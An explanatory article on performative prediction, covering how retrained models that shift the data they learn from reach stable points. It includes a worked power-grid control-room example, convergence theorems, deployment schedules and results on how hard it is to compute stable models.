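# Performative stability when learning systems adapt to the human behavior they induce

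## What happens when a model changes the behavior it learns from?

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome it predicts, because people act on it. For example, if a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet and sends thousands of drivers down it, the road fills up. The term also names a branch of machine learning theory, founded in 2020, that studies what happens when engineers keep retraining such a model on data it helped produce. The underlying worry dates back to the 1920s, when economists wondered whether anyone could forecast an economy in public and be right.

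### Training, deployment and retraining

A predictive model takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. A bank's model might take an applicant's income and payment history and return the chance that the applicant will default. The model has adjustable numbers called parameters, which papers write together as θ (theta). Training means choosing θ so that the predictions fit past cases with known outcomes. Engineers measure the fit with a loss, a rule that scores each prediction against what happened. A common choice is the squared error, (outcome − prediction)². The average loss over all cases is the model's risk, and the goal of training is to find the θ with the lowest risk. Suppose each outcome is recorded as 1 if an event happened and 0 if it did not, and the model has to give a single number for a group of similar cases. Under squared error, the best number is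 the fraction of the group in which the event happened.

Deploying a model means using it on new cases. Textbook theory assumes that these come from the same distribution as the cases it was trained on. A distribution describes how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs. The distribution often changes, which practitioners call distribution shift. A recession, a new road or a hot summer can cause it. The usual remedy is retraining, which means collecting fresh data, fitting a new model and deploying it in place of the old one.

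Retraining catches up with a shift in the data that came from outside, but if the model caused the shift, the new model will move the data again once it is in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that the developers soon need to retrain again, and that in the meantime the model they have in use no longer fits the data.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

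The standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction is a loan, and it comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field when it first appeared in 2020. A bank estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default further. The prediction is self-fulfilling in the sense that it pushes the outcome in the direction it predicted. The bank's estimate was still too low, because it left out the effect of the high rate.

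Kehrenberg and colleagues give an example of a self-negating prediction. After a concert, a navigation system compares the blocked main road from the car park with a small cross-country road and predicts that the small road will be faster. Many drivers see this prediction and take the small road, which then jams.

People sometimes deploy a model to help prevent the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) discusses job centers that score people by their risk of long unemployment and give those with high scores priority for scarce training places. If the training works, those people find jobs sooner, and their high scores look wrong afterwards. A warning system also succeeds when the event it predicts does not occur, which makes its accuracy hard to judge from the record of outcomes alone.

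### Can a published forecast come true?

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in his postdoctoral thesis (Habilitation), published in 1928, that self-negation made economic forecasting impossible. He thought a published forecast would create expectations among the public, whose reactions would then make it false. He also argued that economic data came in samples too small and too mixed for statistics, and that the mechanisms behind prices were too irregular. The historian Robert Leonard, in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (2010), notes that the young Morgenstern sometimes contradicted himself in making these arguments.

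Anticipating the public's reaction does not seem to help the forecaster. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani look back at the regress that had persuaded people of this: the forecaster corrects the forecast for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the corrected forecast, and the forecaster corrects it again, without end.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani answered doubts about whether any prediction could still come true after people had heard it and reacted. Herbert Simon published much the same answer that year. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices and distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. Simon wrote about election polls, which can draw voters toward the leader (the bandwagon effect) or the loser (the underdog effect).

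*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives a version of Simon's argument that can be shown on a graph. Let p be the published prediction and R(p) the outcome that follows its publication, both between 0 and 1. On a graph of R(p) against p, outcome and prediction are equal along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because R(0) can't be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because R(1) can't be more than 1. If R is continuous, the curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point R(p) = p. A forecaster who publishes that p will turn out to be right.

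R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so if R is continuous, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that R(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the corresponding result for several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods.

In an invented example of an underdog effect, a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if a poll predicted she would get none, and 40 percent if it predicted she would get all of it. Between those extremes, her support falls in a straight line as the predicted share rises. The poll comes true only if it predicts 50 percent.

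This answered only the part of Morgenstern's case about reactions. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is. "About the possibility of private prediction it has nothing to say," they wrote of their argument in their conclusion, which Rochberg (1967) reprinted in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. The thin data and the irregular mechanisms therefore remained as much of a problem as before.

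The proof shows that a self-consistent forecast exists but not how to find it, a gap that Perdomo (2025) stresses in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. To pick the right p, the forecaster would have to know the whole curve R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) doubts in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster would ever learn the extent of that belief.

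Even when the curve crosses the diagonal, repeatedly publishing a prediction, observing the outcome and correcting the prediction can produce values that swing back and forth and never settle. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about such a series of corrections converging on a value, but Grunberg and Modigliani replied in a 1965 note that he had misread it. Retraining, however, is such a series, so the existence of a fixed point does not guarantee that it converges.

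Grunberg and Modigliani thought that real-world outcomes normally vary continuously with the forecast. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, think that this condition often fails because people act on thresholds. Suppose that a physician treats only patients whose predicted risk is at least 50 percent, and that 80 percent of a group of patients fall ill without treatment and 20 percent with it. If the forecast for the group is 50 percent or higher, the physician treats them and 20 percent fall ill. If it is lower, they go untreated and 80 percent fall ill. Because the illness rate jumps at the threshold, no single forecast for the group comes true.

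A forecaster can get around this by choosing at random among several predictions. Perdomo showed in 2025 that an algorithm can then find forecasts that match outcomes on average, no matter how abruptly people respond, though matching on average is a weaker result than it sounds.

### The framework of 2020

Economists later built theories of expectations on the 1954 work, but researchers in statistics and machine learning took little notice of it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the basic theory of machine learning continued to assume that models could not affect the source of their data.

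Perdomo and colleagues, including Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, dropped that assumption and changed almost nothing else. They replaced the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(·), which gives the distribution of data that will be observed once a given model is deployed. If the bank deploys the model with parameters θ, D(θ) describes the applicants and repayments it will then record. Both can change, because interest rates affect who repays and applicants who know about the model may change their payment habits. The bank usually doesn't know the map and sees only the data produced by models it has deployed. In the basic version, the data depend only on the current model, so the same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of earlier models.

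Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from a distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model θ now appears twice, as the thing being tested and as a cause of the test data. Ordinary training varies the first θ and holds the data fixed. There are two possible goals for a model, depending on how one treats the second θ.

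A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. In symbols, where "arg min" stands for the θ that makes the quantity smallest:

θ_PS = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

The stable model θ_PS is compared with other models on the data that its own deployment produced. Retraining on these data returns the same model. Engineers can therefore check stability easily by deploying the model, collecting data, retraining, and seeing whether another model fits those data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where nothing one hears challenges what one already believes.

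A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_PO = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ))

The optimal model is the one that performs best when each model is judged on the data it would itself cause. It does at least as well as any stable model, because stable models are included in the comparison, but the two can differ. Optimality is also much harder to check than stability, because we generally can't tell from the available data how people would have responded to a model that nobody deployed.

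In 1954 the fixed point was a forecast that came true. A stable model only has to fit the data it produces better than any other model in the same family. If the family is too simple, every model in it will make errors, including the stable one. The feedback also has a different cause. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered a single forecast, of a price or an election, that a whole public hears. In machine learning, a model makes a separate prediction for each person or case, each prediction changes what happens in that case, and the shift in the data is the sum of these small effects.

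### A control room

An invented example illustrates these definitions. Operators in a grid control room monitor a power line that sometimes carries more current than it safely can. A model predicts the chance p that the line will overload in the next hour, and the operators see this number on their screens. When p is high, they act, for instance by turning one power station down and another up so that less power flows over the line. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example covers only hours that are alike in weather and demand, so the model gives them all the same p and consists of that one number.

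Over many such hours, the line overloads at the rate

observed overload rate = s + b·p, with s = 0.30 and b negative.

The form comes from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), which splits the average outcome into a part that the model can't affect and a part proportional to the prediction. The paper's example is a video site. A video's quality sets a certain watch time, and a high predicted watch time adds to it because the site then displays the video more prominently. This feedback is positive, whereas the feedback in the control room is negative because warnings prevent overloads.

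The letter s is the stable signal. With s = 0.30, the line would overload in 30 of every 100 such hours if the screens showed a risk of zero. The effect of anything the operators do routinely, without prompting from the model, is already included in s. The letter b is the feedback strength, the change in the observed overload rate per unit of predicted risk. It is more negative if operators respond to warnings more readily or if their interventions work better. If they ignored the screens, b would be 0 and the control room would have an ordinary prediction problem. The whole formula is the distribution map, which gives the overload rate that the control room will observe when the model displays a risk of p.

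The straight line is a simplification. If every operator stepped in at exactly the same predicted risk, the overload rate would jump at that point, as in the example of the physician's patients. The straight line represents an average over many shifts and many people, some quicker to act than others, so interventions become gradually more common as p rises. It applies only to values of p that give a rate between 0 and 1. The operators don't have this formula. Their log records how often overloads occurred while the screens showed a particular p, but not s or b.

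## When does repeated retraining settle down?

Repeated retraining settles down if each round's change to the model is smaller than the previous one by at least a fixed proportion. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that this happens when the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

### Retraining in the control room

Suppose the feedback strength b is −0.8, so showing a risk 10 percentage points higher lowers the overload rate by 8 points. The engineers fit their first model to a log from before they installed the screens, when the line overloaded in 30 percent of hours. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the observed rate, so the first model predicts 0.30. With 0.30 on the screens, operators step in often and the overload rate falls to 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.06. The engineers retrain on the new log, and the second model predicts 0.06.

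| Model | Risk on the screens | Overload rate that follows | Distance of the prediction from 0.167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.252 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.252 | 0.098 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 0.221 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.221 | 0.123 | 0.055 |

The stable prediction solves p = 0.30 − 0.8p, so it is 0.30/1.8, or about 0.167. In general it is s/(1 − b), and Hardt shows that each retraining multiplies the distance from it by b. Because b is negative here, the predictions alternate between above and below the stable value. If b were between 0 and 1, they would approach it from one side. The prediction is within one percentage point of the stable value after twelve retrainings beyond the first model, which takes a year if the engineers retrain monthly.

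During the first month, the screens show a risk of 30 percent and the line overloads in 6 percent of the hours, so the model seems to raise far too many alarms. The second month is more dangerous because the screens show 6 percent, the operators rarely step in, and the line overloads in 25 percent of the hours. Each model fits the log it was trained on perfectly but is wrong as soon as it goes live. An engineer who doesn't suspect feedback might look for a fault in the sensors or the code. The best clue to the feedback is the gap between the predicted and actual overload rates, which keeps changing sign as it shrinks from 24 points to 19, 15 and 12.

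*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example about travel times. Rain slows traffic on a route, but when an app predicts a slow trip, some drivers stay away and the trip gets faster. If rain would add 18 minutes without this reaction, and each minute of predicted delay reduces the actual delay by 0.8 minutes, the stable model predicts a delay of 18/1.8 = 10 minutes.

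### The three conditions

The general theorem covers models with many parameters. It puts one condition on the distribution map and two on the loss. Both loss conditions involve the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The gradient is zero at the bottom of a valley in the loss.

Strong convexity means that the loss, plotted against the parameters, is a bowl that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount γ (gamma). Formally, for any data point z and any two models θ and φ,

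ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; φ) + ∇ℓ(z; φ)·(θ − φ) + (γ/2)‖θ − φ‖²

where ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ its gradient and ‖θ − φ‖ the distance between the two sets of parameters. With γ = 0 this is ordinary convexity, which allows flat stretches and straight slopes. In a strongly convex bowl, the gradient at a distance d from the bottom is at least γd.

Smoothness ensures that moving a data point by a distance d changes the gradient at any given model by at most βd.

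Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data shift when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift with the earth mover's distance, W. If we picture two distributions as heaps of earth, W is the least work that turns one heap into the other, counting work as the amount of earth times the distance we carry it. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖.

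The theorem combines these three constants in the feedback ratio, ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and after t retrainings

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρ^t ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

The error therefore falls geometrically, which papers on optimization call a "linear rate".

In the control room, the loss is (y − p)², where y is 1 if the line overloads and 0 if it doesn't. Its gradient, 2(p − y), changes by 2 per unit of p and by 2 per unit of y, so γ and β are both 2 and cancel in ρ. To find ε, suppose one log has an overload rate of 0.30 and another has a rate of 0.06. Turning the first into the second requires moving 24 percent of the probability from 1 to 0, so W is 0.24, the difference between the rates. That difference is always 0.8 times the difference between the predictions, so ε and ρ are both 0.8. Neither depends on the sign of b, so the theorem gives the same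 guarantee for self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions of equal strength.

When the ratio is just under 1, retraining always converges, but it can take too long to be useful. With b = −0.99, the control room would need to retrain about 270 times to come within one percentage point of the stable value, which would take more than 22 years with monthly updates.

### Why retraining brings models closer together

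G(θ) is the model that retraining returns on data produced under θ. A model θ is stable if G(θ) = θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short form of the proof, which shows that, for any two models θ and φ, G(θ) and G(φ) are closer together than θ and φ.

1. Let d be the distance between G(θ) and G(φ). On the data that θ produced, G(θ) is the best model, at the bottom of the bowl. G(φ) lies a distance d away, so by strong convexity the average gradient at G(φ) is at least γd.
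2. On the data that φ produced, G(φ) is itself the best model, so the average gradient there is zero. (A small change to the argument covers models at the edge of the permitted range.)
3. Swapping one set of data for the other therefore changes the gradient at G(φ) by at least γd. By sensitivity, the swap moves the data by at most ε‖θ − φ‖. By smoothness, this changes the gradient by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
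4. It follows that γd ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖. Dividing by γ gives ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖.

If ρ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one stable model. One exists because each change to the model is at most ρ times the previous change, so the changes add up to a finite distance and the models approach a stable limit. There can't be two, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Taking φ to be the stable model shows that each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

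In the control room, the two sides of the inequality in step 4 are equal. The predictions 0.30 and 0.06 are 0.24 apart. Retraining turns them into 0.06 and 0.252, which are 0.192 apart, or 0.8 times the original distance.

Like the 1954 argument about public forecasts, the theorem proves that a fixed point exists, but it also gives a way to reach that point. It doesn't assume that anyone can predict the outcome well, even in private.

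Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, constructed a problem in which plain retraining converges no faster than ρ^t, so nobody can improve the general guarantee without further assumptions. They also found that training on older data along with the latest can speed up convergence. If the control room's engineers fit each new model to the last two logs, weighted equally, the predictions are 0.30, 0.18, 0.108, 0.185, 0.183 and 0.153. In the long run, the swings shrink each round to about 0.63 of their previous size, instead of 0.8, because successive errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. With b = +0.8 the errors would not cancel, and the same averaging would slow convergence, leaving about 0.86 of the error after each round.

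### What goes wrong without the conditions

For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues found an example in which the condition fails and retraining never settles. In the example for strong convexity, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome it causes is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. No one would choose this loss for a real prediction, but it shows the problem clearly. It is a straight line in θ, so even a slight slope puts its minimum at one end of the range. If the deployed θ is positive, y is positive, and the loss on those data is lowest at θ = −1. Once the engineers deploy −1, y becomes negative and the loss is lowest at θ = 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how small ε is. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining finds it only by starting there.

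A loss with a sharp kink, which violates smoothness, can also make retraining cycle endlessly. If the loss meets the conditions but ρ is 1 or more, retraining may cycle or move further away each time.

A response with a threshold violates sensitivity for every value of ε, because a tiny change in the model can shift the data a lot. Suppose every operator steps in when the screens show 20 percent or more, and this cuts the overload rate from 30 percent to 5 percent. If the model predicts 30 percent, the operators step in and the log has a rate of 5 percent. The engineers retrain on that log, the screens show 5 percent, nobody steps in, and the next log has a rate of 30 percent. As with the physician's patients, no prediction comes true, so there is no stable model, and retraining alternates between 30 percent and 5 percent.

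Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give another example of such a jump: schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They show that in a threshold example like this one, fitting each model to all past data removes the large swings. In the control room, the average of all logs would approach 0.20, and the predictions on the screens would hover around the threshold, so small changes in the prediction would still switch every intervention on or off.

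Neural networks don't satisfy the strong convexity condition, because their loss isn't bowl-shaped in the network's parameters, though it usually is in the predictions, as with squared error. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, used convexity in the predictions to prove convergence without convexity in the parameters. Their proof requires a stricter form of sensitivity, which compares the probability of each kind of case under different models. This requirement isn't met if one model leads to cases that could never occur under another.

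### Small steps and limited data

Engineers often update a model by gradient descent, adjusting it slightly in the direction that reduces its loss on recent data, instead of fitting a new one from scratch. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this also converges, but their proof required a stricter limit on ε than for full retraining, and they left open whether the stricter limit was necessary. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it wasn't, because gradient descent with small enough steps converges whenever ρ is below 1. It can fail to converge when ρ is 1 or above.

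Every step uses data from the distribution that the current model causes, rather than the one that the stable model would cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why the steps still lead to the stable model. At a distance d from it, the gradient on the stable model's own data would be at least γd. Using the current model's data instead adds an error of at most εβd. If ρ is below 1, the error is smaller than the gradient, so the step points less than 90 degrees away from the direction that the stable model's data would give. The error also shrinks as the model gets closer.

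In the 2020 paper's simulations of loan applicants who adapt to a bank's model, gradient descent took more rounds than full retraining, but in the control room it takes fewer. If the engineers move the prediction only halfway toward the rate in the latest log, the predictions run 0.30, 0.18, 0.168 and 0.1668. Full retraining overshoots because it doesn't account for the operators' reaction, and the half step happens to correct most of the overshoot. With b = +0.8, half steps would be slower than full retraining.

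The simulations also suggest that the theorem's conditions are stricter than some problems require. Gradient descent converged for the smaller values of ε that Perdomo and colleagues tried, although none of their values met the condition for guaranteed convergence. The conditions cover the worst problem with given constants, so an easier problem may converge without meeting them.

So far each log has been long enough to give the exact overload rate. If a log covers only 100 hours, chance alone will typically move the observed rate by about 4 percentage points, and 80 percent of that error carries over to the next round with the opposite sign. The predictions then keep fluctuating around 0.167, typically by about 6 points, instead of settling there. With 2,500 hours in each log, they would fluctuate by about 1 point. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that retraining reaches the stable model only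 in the limit, so in practice engineers stop once the updates are smaller than some threshold. A threshold well below the noise in the log would keep them retraining for a long time.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that with enough data in every round, the models reach a small neighborhood of the stable model and stay there. Their proof requires ρ to be below one half. The amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of values recorded per case, because the sample must resemble the whole distribution. With ten features and one outcome, halving the size of the neighborhood multiplies the data required by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this exponential growth by controlling only the noise in the gradient.

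Farina and Perdomo later gave the first efficient guarantee for retraining itself with limited data. It applies when engineers fit each model to all the data so far and then pick one of the resulting models at random, so it doesn't ensure that the latest model is stable.

### How often to deploy

Under performative prediction, deploying an update changes the next data point, so the timing of deployment affects learning, which it doesn't when the data are independent of the model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two deployment schedules for stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after every data point. In greedy deployment, engineers deploy the model after each adjustment. In lazy deployment, they make many adjustments offline, using data produced under one deployed model, before they deploy the next.

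Both schedules converge if ρ is below 1. For greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps, as it does without feedback. But the curvature γ in the usual formula becomes γ − εβ, which is γ(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8 this is a fifth of γ, and because the formula squares the curvature, guaranteeing the same expected squared distance eventually takes about 25 times as many steps as without feedback.

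Lazy deployment needs fewer deployments than greedy deployment but more data. Leaving out constant factors, getting the expected squared distance down to 0.0001 takes about 10,000 deployments and 10,000 data points with greedy deployment. With lazy deployment, it takes about 100 deployments and a million data points if the amount of data collected between deployments grows with the square of the number of deployments so far. A video site could collect that much data in days. One power line produces only 8,760 hourly records a year, so a control room would have to pool data from many lines to make this schedule practical. Greedy deployment would instead change the number on the operators' screens every hour, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that making people adapt to new models is itself a drawback.

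The better schedule also depends on the strength of the feedback. In simulations where a model estimated an average that rose with its own estimate, greedy deployment did better when the feedback was weak and lazy deployment when it was strong. Between lazy deployments the data come from a fixed distribution, so lazy deployment resembles full retraining. In the loan simulation, it did much better at a sensitivity far above the theorem's limit. These simulations don't account for people getting tired of a changing model.

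If the data also shift for outside reasons, such as the seasons, the stable model moves while the engineers approach it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantees for both schedules to this case. The bound on total error includes the sum of the stable model's movements, so neither schedule can settle if those movements stay large.

Farina and Perdomo focus on reducing the number of deployments. They observe that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method uses each deployment to rule out part of the remaining range of models, which for a single parameter means repeatedly halving the range. In the control room, the engineers know that the stable prediction lies between 0 and 0.30, so they show 0.15. The logged rate is 0.18, which is higher than the prediction,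 so the stable prediction must be above 0.15. They next show 0.225 and get a rate of 0.12, so it must be below 0.225. After four such trials, the middle of the remaining range is within one percentage point of 0.167, whereas plain retraining takes twelve rounds to get that close.

When ρ is at most 1, this method produces a single stable model. The number of deployments it needs doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1, but it does grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with a thousand parameters would need thousands of deployments. The 2020 guarantee for plain retraining doesn't depend on the number of parameters, provided each round has enough data.

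## What happens when the model's influence is strong?

When the feedback ratio ρ is 1 or more, the basic theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining converges. In the control room, ρ is the size of b, so the guarantee is lost when raising the displayed risk by 1 percentage point lowers the overload rate by 1 point or more. A stable model still exists if the loss is convex, the data respond continuously to the model and the parameters have a limited range. Several papers from 2026 examine how hard it is to find a stable model.

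Suppose the operators react so strongly that b = −1.2. The first model predicts 0.30, as before. The formula then gives an overload rate of 0.30 − 0.36, which is below zero, so in practice the operators prevent every overload and the logged rate is 0. The second model predicts 0, nobody steps in, and the rate returns to 0.30. The third model predicts 0.30 again, and the cycle repeats. Every second month, the screens show no risk while the line overloads in 30 percent of the hours.

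The stable prediction is 0.30/2.2, or about 0.136. If the engineers deploy exactly that number, retraining returns the same number. Otherwise, each retraining multiplies the distance from it by −1.2. If they start one percentage point too high, the prediction reaches 0.26 after 14 retrainings and then alternates between 0 and 0.30.

Retraining can fail to converge even at ρ = 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which retraining moves the model back and forth across the stable point without ever getting closer to it. The control room behaves this way at b = −1, where the stable prediction is 0.15. If the model predicts 0.10, the retrained model predicts 0.20, and the next one predicts 0.10 again.

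### Is retraining at fault, or the problem itself?

Anagnostides and colleagues showed that for models with many parameters, no method is likely to find the stable model quickly in every case once ρ is slightly above 1. A better method might still find it where retraining fails.

Their main result concerns PPAD, a class of problems that the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Every problem in this class has a solution, but finding it can be hard. The standard example is a huge network of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. If a path starts at a known point, at least one path must end somewhere else. A short rule gives the neighbors of any point, but the network can be so large that following the path to its end takes exponentially many steps.

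Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, possibly random ones, from which no player can gain by changing alone. If an algorithm could find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, every other problem in PPAD could also be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

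A stable model resembles a Nash equilibrium, because the model is the best response to the data and the data are people's response to the model. Retraining is like always playing the move that would have won the last round. Two rock-paper-scissors players who both did this would cycle through the moves without settling on one.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete too. The proof disguises other hard problems as retraining problems:

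1. Take a rule T that turns any set of parameters x into another set, and suppose that it is hard to find an x that T leaves unchanged.
2. Imagine a population whose data, once the engineers deploy x, average to a point a small fraction λ of the way from x to T(x).
3. Under squared error, retraining returns that point. A model is therefore stable only if T leaves it unchanged, and anyone who could find the stable model could solve the original problem.
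4. If λ is small, the data mostly follow the deployed model, so the sensitivity and ρ are only slightly above 1.

A small λ also makes unstable models look nearly stable, so a ρ very close to 1 makes the problem hard only if we ask for high precision. A model is stable to within a tolerance η if, judging by the slope of the loss, moving to any other permitted model would reduce the loss by at most η. For η = 0.001, the hard cases begin at a ρ no higher than about 1.07.

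These hard cases can arise even with squared error and a linear response. Suppose the control room's model covered many lines, and relieving one line put more load on others. If predictions had no limits, engineers who knew the distribution map could find the stable ones by solving linear equations. But a predicted risk can't go below 0 or above 1, and each prediction might be at 0, at 1 or in between. With 50 lines, that leaves 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³. The hardness result implies that no shortcut through these combinations is likely to work in every case.

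With a single parameter, the problem is easy at any strength of feedback, as long as the response is continuous. At b = −1.2, the halving search from the previous section tries 0.15, 0.075, 0.1125 and 0.131, and the middle of the remaining range is within half a percentage point of 0.136. With two parameters, the problem is PPAD-hard only for an exponentially small tolerance, far below the noise in any log. This hardness result therefore matters mainly for models with many parameters. It is also a worst-case result, so the problem might be much easier for a particular grid.

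Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that if engineers can only try a model and see what retraining returns, the number of retraining steps they need can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, however they choose the models. This holds for ρ slightly above 1 and even for a fairly loose tolerance. The proof uses a 1989 theorem by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis on the search for fixed points, and the result would hold even if someone found a fast algorithm for PPAD. It doesn't give the number of steps for a model with, say, 20 parameters.

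In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed it, but the results on stable models did not. PPAD-hardness is evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm, which the refutation doesn't provide. The bound on retraining steps needs no unproved assumption. The new 3-SAT algorithm has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

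### Why the boundary lies at 1

If ρ is at most 1, retraining never moves two models further apart. It also leaves the stable model unchanged, so it can't take any other model further away from the stable one. A search can therefore rule out every model that is closer to the old model than to the retrained one, and repeat this step many times to narrow down the remaining region. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that such a search finds a stable model in polynomial time at ρ = 1, where plain retraining may cycle.

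When ρ is above 1, retraining can move a model away from the stable one, so a retraining step may point the search to the wrong side. The polynomial-time method still works if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly η⁴. A slower method from 2025 tolerates an excess proportional to η, which is as much as the hardness result allows, up to a constant factor.

### Mixing several models

In February 2026, Farina and Perdomo avoided the hardness by asking for less than a single stable model. They look for a stable mixture, which is a set of models from which the engineers pick one at random each time. A mixture is stable to within η if

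average of Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ minimum over θ′ of the average of Risk(θ′, D(θ)) + η,

where both averages run over the models θ in the mixture. In other words, if we pool the data that all these models produced, no single model θ′ would have done better on them by more than η.

Online algorithms, which update a model after each round of data, produce such mixtures. The regret of an online algorithm is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret per round shrinks toward zero for any sequence of data. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps is no-regret for convex losses, and retraining on all past data is no-regret for strongly convex losses.

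Farina and Perdomo proved that if such an algorithm runs for T rounds, an equal mixture of its T models is stable to within a tolerance equal to the algorithm's regret divided by T. Regret measures how much worse the deployed models do than the best single model on the pooled data, and the stability of a mixture is defined by the same comparison. Chance differences between the sampled cases and the distributions behind them cancel out on average. No-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, so they also cover people who react strongly or abruptly. For retraining on all past data with a strongly convex loss, the tolerance shrinks in proportion to (1 + log T)/T, whatever the value of ρ.

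When the engineers in the control room use only the latest log at b = −1.2, the predictions alternate between 0.30 and 0, and the average squared error is 0.195. Always predicting 0.15 would have given an error of 0.1275 on the same data, so an equal mixture of 0.30 and 0 isn't stable. If the engineers instead fit each model to all the logs so far, the predictions run 0.30, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.138 and approach 0.136, the one stable prediction. The old logs prevent the model from overshooting, and almost the whole mixture ends up close to 0.136.

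In other cases, the mixture never narrows to a usable prediction. In the earlier example, the operators all step in when the screens show 20 percent or more, which cuts the overload rate from 30 percent to 5 percent. A nearly stable mixture might show slightly less than 20 percent in 60 percent of the hours and slightly more in the rest. The line then overloads in 20 percent of all hours, and no single number would fit the pooled log noticeably better. But the operators never see an accurate warning, because the line overloads in 30 percent of the hours when the screens show the lower number and in 5 percent when they show the higher one. Because the number is chosen at random, two identical hours can also produce different advice, which would be hard to explain to the people on shift.

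The result extends to several organizations whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier guarantee for this setting required the square root of the sum of the squared feedback ratios to be below 1. With four equally influential apps, each ratio would have to be below one half. Farina and Perdomo show that, without any such limit, if every organization uses a no-regret algorithm, the joint sequence of models is stable on average, meaning that none of them would have done noticeably better on its own data with one fixed model.

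### Reaching stability with few deployments

A no-regret algorithm may need many deployments. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, reaching a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Farina and Perdomo's September 2026 method, which includes the halving search, needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to d·log(1/η), where d is the number of parameters. They proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when η is small.

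With several parameters, the search uses the gradient from the latest deployment to make each cut. Without further deployments, it then computes weights for the models it has already tried. The weighted mixture is stable however people respond. If ρ is at most 1 and the loss meets the usual conditions, the weighted mean of the models' parameters is itself a stable model. This was the first method with a proof that it finds a stable model from limited data at ρ = 1. The polynomial-time search by Anagnostides and colleagues assumes each retraining is exact.

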